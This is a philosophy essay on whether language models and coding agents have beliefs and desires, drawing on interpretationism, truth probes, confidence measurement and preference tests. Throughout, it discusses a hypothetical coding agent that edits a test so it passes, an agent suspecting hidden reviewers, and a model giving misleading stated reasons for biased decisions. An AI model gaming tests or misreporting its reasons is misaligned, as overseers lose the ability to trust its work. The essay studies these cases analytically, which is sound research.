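With p = 0.8 and v = w = 1, this compares 0.8 with 0.2, and with p = 0.5, v = 4 and w = 1, it compares 2 with 0.5. The ratio is four to one in both cases, so both agents edit the test. But the first agent is fairly sure that the test is wrong, while the second has no idea and cares four times as much about correcting a wrong test as about correcting a wrong program. We could try to distinguish them with a separate reward for predicting what a calendar for February 1900 shows. The first agent should bet on 28 days, and the second should be indifferent. This works only if the reward is worth the same to the agent whichever answer is right. That is plausible for a small reward, but it is another assumption about what the agent wants.

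Some alternatives may fit the results of every trial that anyone could practically run. For example, the agent might want the code to be correct, or it might want the code to be what careful programmers would call correct. These desires lead to different actions only when careful programmers are wrong, and an agent that learned from their work may share their mistakes. Someone deciding whether to let the agent edit tests unsupervised can ignore this difference, but they need to know whether the agent wants correct code or a high score, and the trials provide evidence about that.

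### Changing answers and assumed characters

If attitudes depend on patterns of behaviour, erratic behaviour is a reason not to ascribe them. In March 2025, Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. In one attempt it answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed 27 as cobalt and concluded that the answer was cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. Schwitzgebel concluded that the models of the time did not generally meet his conditions for belief*, although they did much better with common knowledge such as the capital of France. Those models are now old, but the examples show that behaviour can also be evidence that an ascription was wrong.

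How much a failure counts against ascribing a belief depends on what best explains the failure. Grzankowski and colleagues use the analogy of a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The student has probably memorised the tutor's questions. But language models have miscounted the letter r in "strawberry" for another reason, which is that they receive the word in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter. They have also gone wrong on an old riddle about a surgeon who can't operate on a boy because "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models gave it even in a version where the mother had just died. People make a similar mistake when they answer "two" to the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", but nobody infers from this that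 they have no beliefs about Noah.

This defence works as long as the failures are limited. Lederman and Mahowald give the example of a model that invents a job at Harvard for a professor called Lu. It may still be useful to say that the model believes Lu works there, because we can then predict that it will put Lu's office in Cambridge. If its answers to further questions about Lu were wildly inconsistent, we could predict nothing, so the ascription would have no point. Researchers have to measure whether a particular model is stable enough.

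Role-play raises a different problem. A chatbot playing a flat-earther will say that the earth is flat, which fits the character's beliefs. But an actor who plays a flat-earther has her own beliefs, and still trusts the airline's route when she flies home. Schwitzgebel treats preparing for a role as masking a person's usual dispositions without removing them. We can look for something similar in a model by checking whether it still calculates flight routes correctly while in character. If nothing stayed the same from one character to the next, we could at most ascribe beliefs to the characters.

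Actions are harder to dismiss as role-play. When a coding agent playing a careful programmer changes the test, the file really changes, and the agent may go on to change others. If the agent pursues correct code under every character its instructions assign, the desire is plausibly its own. If it does so only as the careful programmer, we should ascribe the desire to the agent in that role and not expect it in others.

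### Thermostats and lookup tables

Lederman and Mahowald argue that we can ascribe attitudes this freely without also ascribing them to falling apples, because an apple's supposed desire to reach the ground gives us less accurate predictions than gravity does across a wide range of circumstances, and isn't a simpler explanation. Thermostats are a harder case, because we can predict a thermostat's behaviour perfectly by supposing that it believes the room is too cold and wants it warmer. The computer scientist John McCarthy accepted such ascriptions as legitimate but thought them more useful for machines whose workings we don't understand.

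That seems to make a machine's beliefs depend on our ignorance, so that a language model might lose its beliefs once engineers understood it well enough. Dennett has a good reply. An observer who could predict every movement of a person's body from physics would still miss a pattern, because the person could achieve the same thing by countless different movements. Likewise, a coding agent might correct the leap-year rule by rewriting a line, calling a library or deleting a faulty function, and we see what these edits have in common only when we consider what the agent is trying to do. By contrast, describing what a thermostat wants adds almost nothing to a description of its switch. On this reply, a thermostat has attitudes only in a very thin sense, regardless of how much anyone knows about switches.

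The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length and looks up what to say. It would talk as well as a person, yet it seems to have no thoughts. Nobody could build it, because the table would be too large. If a speaker had just 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each of ten turns, the table would have to cover 1,000¹⁰, or 10³⁰, conversations. But if such a machine is conceivable, then having beliefs can't just be a matter of behaving as a believer would.

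Superficialists who count only behaviour have to accept that Block's machine has beliefs. Schwitzgebel says that on such views even an entity made of solid balsa wood would have beliefs, if it always acted and reacted as a believer does. Because his own account includes experience, he can deny that the machine fully believes anything, but he has to grant it belief*. Cappelen and Dever can accept that the machine has no beliefs, since they treat behaviour as evidence and evidence can mislead. They add that a sceptic who uses Block's machine to argue that language models lack beliefs has to say what the machine is missing, show that nothing can have beliefs without it, and show that language models are missing it too.

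Most obviously, the table does not reuse information. Its entry for a question about Alice's home is independent of its entry for a question about her country. In the binding experiments, by contrast, language models used the same tags to answer different questions. This is a good reason to think they are unlike Block's machine, but this evidence comes from looking inside them.

John Searle would say that language models also lack states with meaning of their own. We can call a dry lawn thirsty, but only as a figure of speech, and a French sentence about thirst has its meaning only because French speakers gave it one. If a model's states likewise have only a meaning borrowed from us, perhaps they can't be beliefs. Cappelen and Dever reply with the example of Alex, who believes that quarks come in three colours. She can think about quarks because she learned a language in which other people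 had already given "quark" its meaning, and she still has a real belief. A sceptic can insist that Alex must have some other thoughts whose content isn't borrowed, perhaps those that come from perception. Cappelen and Dever argue that even these owe their content partly to something outside her, because evolution selected the systems that produce them. The sceptic then has to explain why training can't give a state its content if evolution can.

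### Whether training and mechanism debunk an ascription

Critics often say that a language model only appears to have beliefs, and they cite how it works or how developers trained it. Grzankowski and colleagues distinguish two versions of this argument: that these facts make beliefs unnecessary to explain the model's behaviour, and that they rule beliefs out.

To show that a belief is superfluous, a critic needs a competing explanation that is better than the one that mentions the belief. "The agent edited the test because a series of matrix multiplications made those tokens likely" does not obviously compete, any more than an account of Carla's neurons competes with the explanation that she wanted a beer. Saying that developers trained the model to predict the next token does not help either. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that predicting how "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man,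 therefore Socrates is" continues can itself be a task in logical reasoning. The critic's explanation assumes less, but it would fit equally well if the agent had left the test alone. Supposing that the agent wants correct code lets us predict what it will do when the scorer has a locked copy of the test.

They do accept that debunking is plausible for one kind of output, a model's claims to have conscious experiences. The training text contains many reports of experiences, which provide a rival explanation for these claims. The same reasoning should make us cautious when a model states its own desires. People often write that they want to be honest, so a model might write this whether or not it wants to be honest. Correct behaviour in the four trials is harder to explain this way, because the agent has to adapt to unfamiliar circumstances.

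Emily Bender and colleagues defend an argument of the second kind. They hold that a language model produces text without communicative intent, because its training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a model may learn to represent what people think while learning to predict their writing or to produce answers they rate highly. They add that cognitive science is too young to say confidently which histories a mind requires.

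These replies convincingly answer the claim that training or mechanism debunks every ascription. But facts about training can still undermine a particular one. If developers rewarded the agent whenever the tests passed and never checked whether it had changed them, the agent is more likely to want the score and less likely to want correct code, though this gives no reason to think that it wants nothing.

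### What behaviour may never settle

Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", since wherever there is one there is the other. If the linguist adjusts the translation of other words to suit, both translations fit everything the speakers do, and Quine thought nothing else could make one of them right. Similarly, everything a coding agent does might fit both beliefs about files and beliefs about momentary stages of files. But the same is true of programmers, so this is no special reason to deny that the agent has beliefs.

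Davidson accepted some indeterminacy and thought it harmless. He thought that two interpretations that fit all the possible evidence describe the same facts in different ways, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. This is plausible when one interpretation refers to files and the other to stages of files. It is implausible that wanting correct code and wanting a high score are the same desire described in different ways, but those desires would not fit all the possible evidence equally well, at least if we hold the agent's other beliefs fixed. If we can't tell after four trials which desire the agent has, that is probably because we haven't run enough trials.

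In the remaining pairs, a strange belief makes up for a strange desire, as with the agent that suspects a hidden reviewer. With people, we usually rule these out by charity. We don't seriously consider that a colleague who writes good code has no interest in it and fears secret inspectors, partly because we know what people tend to want. We know much less about what training leads an agent to want, and an agent that has learned about such tests may have good reason to suspect that someone is watching. If we extend the same charity to the agent, we may credit it with our own aims. Lewis's version of charity is safer here, because it requires us to ascribe the beliefs and desires that a system with this particular history would sensibly have.

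Lewis's interpreter could also look at the activations. Suppose researchers found where the agent carries information about the scorer and blocked that information. If the agent then stopped editing tests, this would suggest it had edited them for the sake of the score. If it still corrected wrong tests and left right ones alone, this would favour the other pair. For Lewis, such results could help settle what the agent wants. But an interpretationist who admits only behaviour must say that if two interpretations fit everything the agent would ever do, nothing inside the agent makes one of them correct.

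### Ascribing attitudes without looking inside

We may be justified in saying what an agent wants without knowing any internal facts about it, even if some of those facts matter to whether it wants it. Similarly, we can know that a car has fuel because it has just driven up a hill, without opening the tank. What is in the tank still matters, and we would change our minds if we noticed a tow rope.

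Cappelen and Dever claim that finding an internal representation is neither necessary nor sufficient for establishing a mental state. To show that it isn't necessary, they imagine a speaker who produces sentences using rough shortcuts, while a module in her brain that contains all the rules of grammar checks them only now and then. Researchers who examined her brain while she spoke would find the shortcuts but miss the rules she follows. Even a linguist who corrected her from outside could do the module's job. To show that it isn't sufficient, they describe researchers who work out which image most strongly activates one part of a network and think it looks like a dog's snout. The researchers supply the label, but something else has to make that part of the network represent snouts.

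Both examples are good reasons not to trust a probe over everything else we know about a system. They do not show that internal evidence is worthless, and Cappelen and Dever accept that it can support conclusions about thought when combined with philosophical argument. We would also learn more from blocking the information about the scorer than from a labelled picture, because we would see what the agent uses the information for.

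For Schwitzgebel, internal facts matter only because they support dispositions. But he still has a reason to look inside, because a disposition covers untested situations. Two agents might pass all four of our trials and differ in a fifth, and facts about their activations might be the only evidence of the difference beforehand. Dennett thinks we should normally ascribe beliefs to a system before we look for representations in it. Once the ascriptions work well, we have good reason to look for internal states that we can interpret as representations.

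Even representationalists, who identify beliefs with internal states, can ascribe beliefs from behaviour, as a doctor can diagnose measles from a rash. Grzankowski and colleagues treat everyday ascriptions as a reasonable starting point that further evidence can overturn. If researchers discovered that a chatbot was a lookup table, representationalists would have to stop ascribing beliefs to it, but superficialists who consider only behaviour would not.

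The argument from structure has an unstated assumption that we must find the right internal states before we ascribe beliefs and desires. Anyone who accepts behaviour as evidence can reject this assumption without rejecting premise 3. If believing required internal states that match the structure of propositions, an agent's success in a wide range of trials would be evidence that it had such states, just as the car's climb is evidence that it has fuel.

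## What measurements of belief and preference add

Suppose a language model behaves as if it believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. It says so when asked, gives a visitor directions from the Gare du Nord, and corrects a user who puts the tower in Lyon. This behaviour is enough to justify ascribing the belief. But measuring the model's activations, or its answers to thousands of varied prompts, might still change our minds, because good answers about the tower could come from something other than a belief about it.

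### Information, use and error

Millière and Buckner treat the two sources of content described earlier, information and use, as conditions for representation. A pattern of activations must reliably carry information about what it represents, and the system must use that information.

Researchers can test whether a model carries information about grammatical number and whether it uses that information. In "The keys to the cabinet are missing", the verb has to agree with "keys", although "cabinet" is closer. For the first test, researchers train a probe to tell from the model's activations whether the subject is singular or plural, then check the probe on new sentences. For the second, they erase the information about number and leave the rest of the activations alone. When Lasri and colleagues did this in 2022, the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. A similar test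 for the tower would read its location from the activations, change it there, and check whether the model sends the visitor somewhere else.

A state that passes both tests might still not represent anything, because a representation must be able to be wrong. In Millière and Buckner's example, flies usually cause a certain neural state in a frog, but bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "fly or bee", and the frog never makes a mistake. Similarly, in a language model, text about the half-size replica of the Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas might sometimes produce the same pattern as text about the original. On a purely causal theory, that pattern would represent "the tower or its replica", and the model could never confuse them.

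The usual solution is that a state represents what a history of selection has given it the function of tracking. For the frog that history is evolution, and for a language model it is training. It is harder to say what training selects for. Training to predict the next token seems to select for states that track words. But according to Millière and Buckner, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière have argued that later training on human preferences favours states that help the model get facts right, which would give those states the function of tracking the world. This argument works better where the people who rate the answers check the facts than where they reward whatever sounds right.

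Once we have a standard of correctness, we can ask whether an error comes from a false representation. Suppose the model sends a visitor to Rome to see the Eiffel Tower. If its activations encode Rome as the tower's location, and changing this to Paris corrects the directions, the model probably represented the tower as being in Rome. If the activations already encoded Paris, and the model used them in other answers, the error arose somewhere else. We should then stop ascribing the false belief we inferred from the directions.

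### Representations without settled dispositions

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They think the evidence for representations is strong and the evidence for stable dispositions is inconclusive.

Part of their case for representations comes from Othello-GPT, a network that learned the board game from lists of moves. Using probes, researchers could read the state of the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7%. Othello has four possible opening moves. When researchers left every game with one of these openings out of the training data, the network did equally well on those games. This is hard to explain if it had only memorised games.

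Gurnee and Tegmark also read facts about the real world from the activations of Llama-2 models, including the locations of cities and landmarks and the dates of events. This still worked when they reworded the prompts. Other researchers have traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from a prompt to an answer. The model combined facts stored separately, and it used largely the same internal features for a given concept in English, French and Chinese. This contrasts with the earlier finding that an editing method handled "cheese" and "fromage" separately. If a model uses the same features when it reads about "the Eiffel Tower" and "la tour Eiffel", that is some evidence that it represents the tower and not just an English phrase.

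Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that models have beliefs and desires, because these also have to lead to action in a fairly stable way. The best evidence that models have them comes from coding agents, which break a task into smaller ones, write a plan, follow it, and change it when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein think the case is complicated because an agent's goals come from a user's prompt, each session starts without memories of the last, and training, standing instructions and the user's requests may conflict without any clear order of priority.

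The first complication is the least serious. A programmer who wants the tests to pass only because her manager told her to make sure they do still wants them to pass. The lack of memory affects what an agent has learned about a particular program more than what it believes about the Eiffel Tower, because the network's weights stay the same between sessions. The last complication is a real problem for desire reports, because an agent that appears to want the tests to pass may just have several competing tendencies that happen to agree on this task.

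Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability across prompts as potentially the most serious threat, and they consider two replies. The first is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. This fits the desire for the tests to pass, which need not outlast the task. The second is that a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its changing answers are insincere. This reply requires evidence that the answers change with what would please the user. For example, if ChatGPT prefers waffles in one conversation and eggs in another, a desire to please explains the change only if the prompts indicated what the user liked.

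Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss an argument based on Grace Helton's view that a thinker has a belief only if it can revise that belief in response to strong evidence against it. A trained model's weights do not change during a conversation, so it may seem unable to revise anything. They reply that models do adapt to what they read. If a user supplies convincing news reports that engineers have moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, a model might plan a trip to Rome for the rest of the conversation, but in the next one it would send people to Paris again. The active belief would have changed while the information in the weights stayed the same. Active beliefs can therefore meet Helton's condition, but it is unclear whether the information stored in the weights should count as belief.

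### Four criteria for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for recognising a belief in a model's activations. They look for an internal state that distinguishes claims the model treats as true from claims it treats as false, and that helps determine what the model writes. A state can satisfy each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

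| Criterion | What it requires | What we would expect for the Eiffel Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Readings of the state are mostly correct for settled facts that the model should know | "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" reads as true, and so do most other well-known facts |
| Coherence | The readings fit together logically and survive rewording | "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" reads as false, and "Paris is where the Eiffel Tower stands" reads as true |
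| Uniformity | One method of reading works for different subjects | The method that works for towers also works for numbers and plants |
| Use | The model uses the state as a belief when it produces text | If researchers change the reading to false, the model stops sending visitors to Paris |

None of these criteria requires sentence-like parts. Coherence comes closest, because the method has to work for logical combinations of claims. If c is the model's confidence that the tower is in Paris, its confidence that the tower is not in Paris should be about 1 − c, and its confidence that the tower is in Paris and Proust was French should be no more than c. A system could meet these requirements without storing a separate symbol for "and". Herrmann and Levinstein report that Marks and Tegmark found it easier to read the truth of logically complex sentences from later layers, as we would expect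 if a model evaluates the simpler claims first.

Accuracy applies to the readings as a group, so individual beliefs can be false. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking instead whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence. A model trained only on texts that put the tower in Rome would be reasonable to believe that the tower is there. They prefer accuracy because it is easier to test, and because true beliefs help explain why models succeed. Measuring accuracy is a sensible way to check a probe, but it would be a mistake to make accuracy a condition for having beliefs, since the model trained on misleading texts could still have many beliefs.

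Uniformity is mainly useful to researchers, who want to apply a probe to questions they cannot answer themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense. So if a probe works on statements about cities but fails on statements about computer programs, we have a reason not to use it to check whether a coding agent believes a test is wrong, but no reason to stop ascribing that belief to the agent.

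Failing the use criterion is more serious, but use is also the hardest criterion to test. In an example Herrmann and Levinstein imagine, someone is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that "Umbrellas help keep people dry" reads as false, and the model recommends the newspaper. If we conclude that the model had been using a belief about umbrellas, as we naturally would, we are assuming that it was trying to keep the person dry. If it had been trying to get the person wet, the same belief would have led it to recommend the apple. As with Stalnaker's paired definitions of belief and desire, we can't tell what a belief should lead to without assuming something about what the system wants.

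Herrmann and Levinstein look inside models partly because they found the behavioural evidence very limited. In 2024 they wrote that language models did not plan for the long term and could do little except produce text. Coding agents have since made that reason much weaker. It still applies somewhat to a chatbot that only answers questions, because a belief may affect only its further answers.

### Probes for truth

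In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell tried to detect from a model's internal state whether it treats a claim as true. They gave the model statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", recorded its activations, and trained a probe to tell from the activations alone which statements were true. The probe was quite accurate on their data.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the data contained no negations. They added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" and "Penguins cannot fly", and even trained the probes on some other negated sentences. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and training method. Random guessing would give about 50%.

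A probe could do well at first and then fail like this if it only detected whether a sentence mentions things that belong together. It would correctly accept "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and reject "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome", but it would also accept "The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" and reject "The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome". It would be right about every plain statement and wrong about every negated one, so its accuracy would be 50% on a test with equal numbers of each.

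In 2022, Burns and colleagues had tried a different approach, training a probe without labelling statements as true or false. They looked for coherent readings, in which a statement and its negation received opposite values. We can check coherence without knowing which statement is true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. However, many other properties are just as coherent as truth. A probe might detect what would be true in some other possible world, or what most people in Western countries believe. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was also fragile.

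Later probes have done better. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that work by Marks and Tegmark in 2024 and by Bao and colleagues in 2025 suggests that many of these problems can be overcome. Marks and Tegmark found that truth has a clear linear structure in the activations of sufficiently large models. They also made models treat a true statement as false, or a false one as true, by changing activations along the truth direction they had found.

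Friedman and Duede describe work by Bürger and colleagues that may explain the trouble with negation. Bürger's team found two directions for truth in the activations. One separates true from false statements in general, and the other depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. The simplified version below uses invented units, and its second direction reverses for negated statements.

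| Statement | General direction | Direction that depends on negation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in Paris (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| The Eiffel Tower is in Rome (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Rome (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| The Eiffel Tower is not in Paris (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

If researchers train a probe only on the first two statements, the training data don't favor either direction. If the probe then adds the two readings, the sum doesn't show whether the last two statements are true. This would explain why accuracy on negated statements was close to chance even if the model did distinguish truth from falsehood. The early failures were therefore evidence that the probes were flawed, but only weak evidence that language models lack beliefs.

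Goldstein and Levinstein mention more recent methods that don't need a probe for one particular property. Some researchers break activations down into many recurring features without deciding in advance what to look for. In 2026 Karvonen and colleagues trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary questions about them. These "activation oracles" could detect undesirable tendencies that further training had introduced into a model. They could also be useful for finding beliefs, but researchers would have to check their answers, which could be fluent but made up.

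### Testing false beliefs put in by training

Since developers control what a model learns from, they can also give it a false belief on purpose, for example by training it further on documents written as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Such a model could help researchers find out what a probe is tracking, which accuracy on known facts doesn't settle. For an ordinary model, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" is true, widely believed and presumably believed by the model, so a probe that classifies it as true could be tracking any of these. If a probe that researchers had developed on other facts classified "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" as true in the retrained model, it would be tracking what the model takes to be true rather than what is true or widely believed.

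The experiment can also test how deeply the model holds the new belief. A model that had only learned to answer "Rome" would fail on questions that did not mention the city. For example, it would probably say that the signs around the tower are written in French. Someone could also tell the model it had made a mistake and see whether it gave up the claim at once, or ask it to choose a hotel within walking distance of the tower. The edited GPT-J passed a test of this kind when it gave travel advice, but failed the reverse prompt.

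Such tests might show that the answer "Rome" is not enough for belief. If the retrained model says the tower is in Rome only when asked questions like those in its training, we should ascribe at most a very narrow belief. If it books hotels in Rome, defends its choice, and works out that visitors will pass Italian signs, it is hard to see what more a belief about the tower's location would require. This would still be a belief even though developers put it there, because people also get false beliefs from unreliable books.

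### How confident is the model?

People can believe something more or less firmly, so we might also want to know a model's degree of belief that the tower is in Paris. Millière and Buckner cite Keeling and Street (2025) as arguing that all the main methods of measuring this are unreliable.

The simplest method is to ask. But a program generates the model's text partly at random, so the model may report 90% confidence the first time and 75% the second. Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answer is "Paris". The count depends on a setting called the temperature, which controls how random the program's choices are. If the network gives "Paris" a probability p and "Rome" the rest, and T is the temperature, the program will choose "Paris" with a probability of

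p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)).

If a language model gives one of two possible answers a probability of 80% at a temperature of 1, that probability is 94% at a temperature of 0.5 and 67% at 2. The user can therefore change the measured confidence without changing the network.

Researchers could avoid this by reading the probability p directly from the network, but then they face what Keeling and Street call the bridging problem. The number is the probability of a token, whereas a degree of belief concerns a proposition. A model might give "Paris" a low probability after "The Eiffel Tower is in" because it is also likely to continue with "the French capital" or "central Paris". The low probability would then reflect uncertainty about wording, not about where the tower is. They could add up the probabilities of all continuations that express the same proposition, but they would first have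 to decide which ones do, and philosophers disagree about how finely to distinguish propositions.

Economists often measure people's confidence by paying them for accurate forecasts. Under a rule that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, someone who reports a confidence of x in a claim receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. A person who is 80% confident can expect 84 cents for reporting 0.8 but only 80 cents for reporting complete certainty, so honest reporting earns more. Herrmann and Levinstein object that a language model can't receive money and may not care about it. We could offer a coding agent a higher score instead, but this would work only if the agent wanted a high score, and whether it does may be what we are trying to find out.

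These objections show that we shouldn't take any of these numbers as the model's degree of belief. They are less serious for comparisons between answers. Changing the temperature alters how often the model answers "Paris", but if "Paris" was more likely than "Rome" before the change, it never becomes less likely than "Rome". If "Paris" also remains much more likely however we word the question, we can reasonably say that the model is more confident of Paris than of Rome, but not that it is, say, 94% sure of Paris.

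### From having a goal to having a desire

Researchers have done less to find desires in a model's activations than to find beliefs, partly because they disagree about what to look for. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes a desire to be a representation of a target state, or a ranking of possible states. By this standard, a coding agent that keeps "All tests pass" as its target has a desire. The paper concludes that we have good reason to view many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires.

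Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that only systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents. Supervised learning adjusts a system to produce the outputs in its training examples, whereas reinforcement learning adjusts it according to rewards that depend on what its outputs lead to. Butlin claims that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs, meaning how useful they are for bringing something about. A network that has only learned to imitate programmers' edits would not meet Butlin's condition for agency, but it would if developers also rewarded it whenever its edits made tests pass.

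An agent in this sense pursues goals, but it might not have desires in the fuller sense that Millière and Buckner attribute to Butlin, which requires a coherent, integrated set of learned goals. Suppose a coding agent has learned to make tests pass and to keep programs short. Its goals are not integrated if each one controls its behavior in different circumstances and never affects the other. If it will accept a few extra lines of code to pass an important test but not a trivial one, it is weighing the goals against each other, as someone with several desires does.

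*AI Wellbeing* requires less. Its main example is a group of language agents that Park and colleagues placed in Smallville, a simulated town. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent visited every resident, invited them, asked what they would like to do at the party, and included their suggestions in its plans. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. The agents also considered their goals when deciding which new observations deserved attention, and some philosophers regard this effect on attention as part of desire.

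On some other theories, a desire for something must include a disposition to enjoy it, so an agent without conscious experience has no desires. *AI Wellbeing* argues against this condition, since someone could act out of duty without taking pleasure in it. Butlin's requirement is harder to answer, because the researchers wrote the party into the agent's description and the agent did not learn to want it. It seems best to say that the agent wanted the party in the ordinary sense in which someone can want to finish a job they were given, but this tells us little about whether it had a character of its own.

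*AI Wellbeing* also discusses Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. One example is Warren Quinn's man who turns on every radio he sees, without wanting to hear anything or seeing any point in it. *AI Wellbeing* suggests that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action if it arrives at it by reasoning towards its basic goals, but not if the action is a mere habit. We could check whether a coding agent is genuinely attracted to making tests pass by telling it that the tests no longer serve any purpose. If it still made them pass, we might have to say only that it tends to do so, not that it wants them to pass.

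### Are a model's preferences consistent?

A desire usually goes with preferences. Someone who wants the program to be correct will prefer a correct program to an incorrect one, other things being equal. Researchers can ask a model to choose between pairs of options and see whether its choices fit together. Suppose a coding agent would rather repair the program (R) than ask for help (H), rather ask for help than edit the test (E), and rather edit the test than repair the program. If u is how much it values each option, then

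u(R) > u(H) > u(E) > u(R),

which is impossible. No ranking fits these choices.

Avoiding such circles on a single short test is only weak evidence that a model has preferences. If an agent had no preferences and chose at random in each of the three comparisons, there would be eight equally likely results. Only two of them are circular, so the agent would look consistent 75% of the time. If we then repeated the comparisons in different words, it would give all the same answers only one time in eight. Consistency across wordings is therefore much better evidence of a preference.

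Experiments with games show how hard such choices can be to interpret. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a study in which Mei and colleagues had ChatGPT play the Ultimatum Game. In this game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum of money with a receiver, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. A version based on GPT-3 tended to offer more after playing the receiver, while the version based on GPT-4 made the same offers as before. But GPT-4 tended to ask for a smaller share as the receiver after playing the proposer.

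Goldstein and Levinstein take such behaviour to suggest that models can reason about other players. GPT-3's desire might have stayed the same while it came to believe that low offers risk refusal. But it might also have become more generous, or merely followed the pattern of the earlier conversation. We could start to separate these explanations by telling it that the other player must accept any offer. If it only wanted as much money as possible, it should then offer very little.

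The evidence on stability is also mixed. Coding agents can pursue a goal over many steps and return to it after failures, which is hard to explain if they have no lasting tendency to bring anything about. But Goldstein and Levinstein also cite Millière's 2025 argument that current training methods produce only shallow tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. Both could be right, since an agent could pursue one goal throughout a task but a different one when someone words the task differently. The agent's persistence supports saying that it wants the tests to pass now, while Millière's argument, if correct, would undermine saying that it always wants this.

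Preferences also have to guide action. If an agent says it would rather ask for help than edit a test, but edits the test whenever it can, we should judge its preference by what it does. Friedman and Duede note that models' accounts of how they reached an answer are often misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews people for jobs. It might reject candidates because of their race and give a respectable reason each time. Researchers could show that the stated reason was not the real one by comparing many candidates who differ only in race, but they could not show this from any single interview.

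### Why measurements inside a model depend on behaviour

Friedman and Duede doubt that internal evidence can identify beliefs and desires without a wide study of behaviour. One of their arguments concerns acceptance, which Michael Bratman distinguished from belief. Someone who accepts a claim treats it as a good enough basis for action in a certain context. A lawyer may accept that her client is innocent while she prepares the defence, even if she doesn't believe it.

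A coding agent might accept in this sense that a test is right because the user said so. The claim would influence what the agent did and fit with other things it accepted, and a probe might classify it as true. The agent's acceptance could then meet Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria without being a belief. Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the practical stakes to distinguish acceptance from belief. Suppose the agent treats the test as right when an error would do no harm, but stops doing so when an error would delay a shipment of medicine, although it has no new evidence about the test. It probably accepted the claim without believing it. If we had ascribed the belief after watching the agent on a single harmless task, we would then have been wrong.

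The labels that researchers use also affect what they find. Probes on Othello-GPT give very different results depending on whether researchers label each disc by its color or by whether it belongs to the player about to move. Activations don't come with labels, so researchers have to choose them and test how well they fit what the network does.

Friedman and Duede compare this with a dispute in neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields and adjust them when another fish's field interferes with their own. Scientists had studied this response by applying electrical signals to the whole fish. When they observed fish catching prey, they realised that such broad signals come mainly from other fish communicating, and that prey produce much narrower ones. They then applied narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism. Until they knew how the fish hunted, they had not known what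 to look for in its nervous system.

This is a good argument against trying to find out what a model believes from its activations alone. Goldstein and Levinstein expect complete access to a model's internal states to make it easier to tell whether the model has beliefs, and Friedman and Duede are right that such access is not enough. But even if we need behaviour to interpret an internal measurement, the measurement can later correct what we concluded from behaviour. People first trusted thermometers because the readings broadly agreed with what felt hot and cold. Now, if a lukewarm bath feels hot to someone whose hand has just been in icy water, we trust the thermometer reading over the feeling.

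We could trust a truth probe in the same way if its readings matched what models did across many subjects and situations. If such a probe classified "This test is wrong" as false while a coding agent wrote "I corrected an error in the test", we would have good reason to doubt that the agent believed its explanation, and to run the trial in which the scorer keeps a locked copy of the test.
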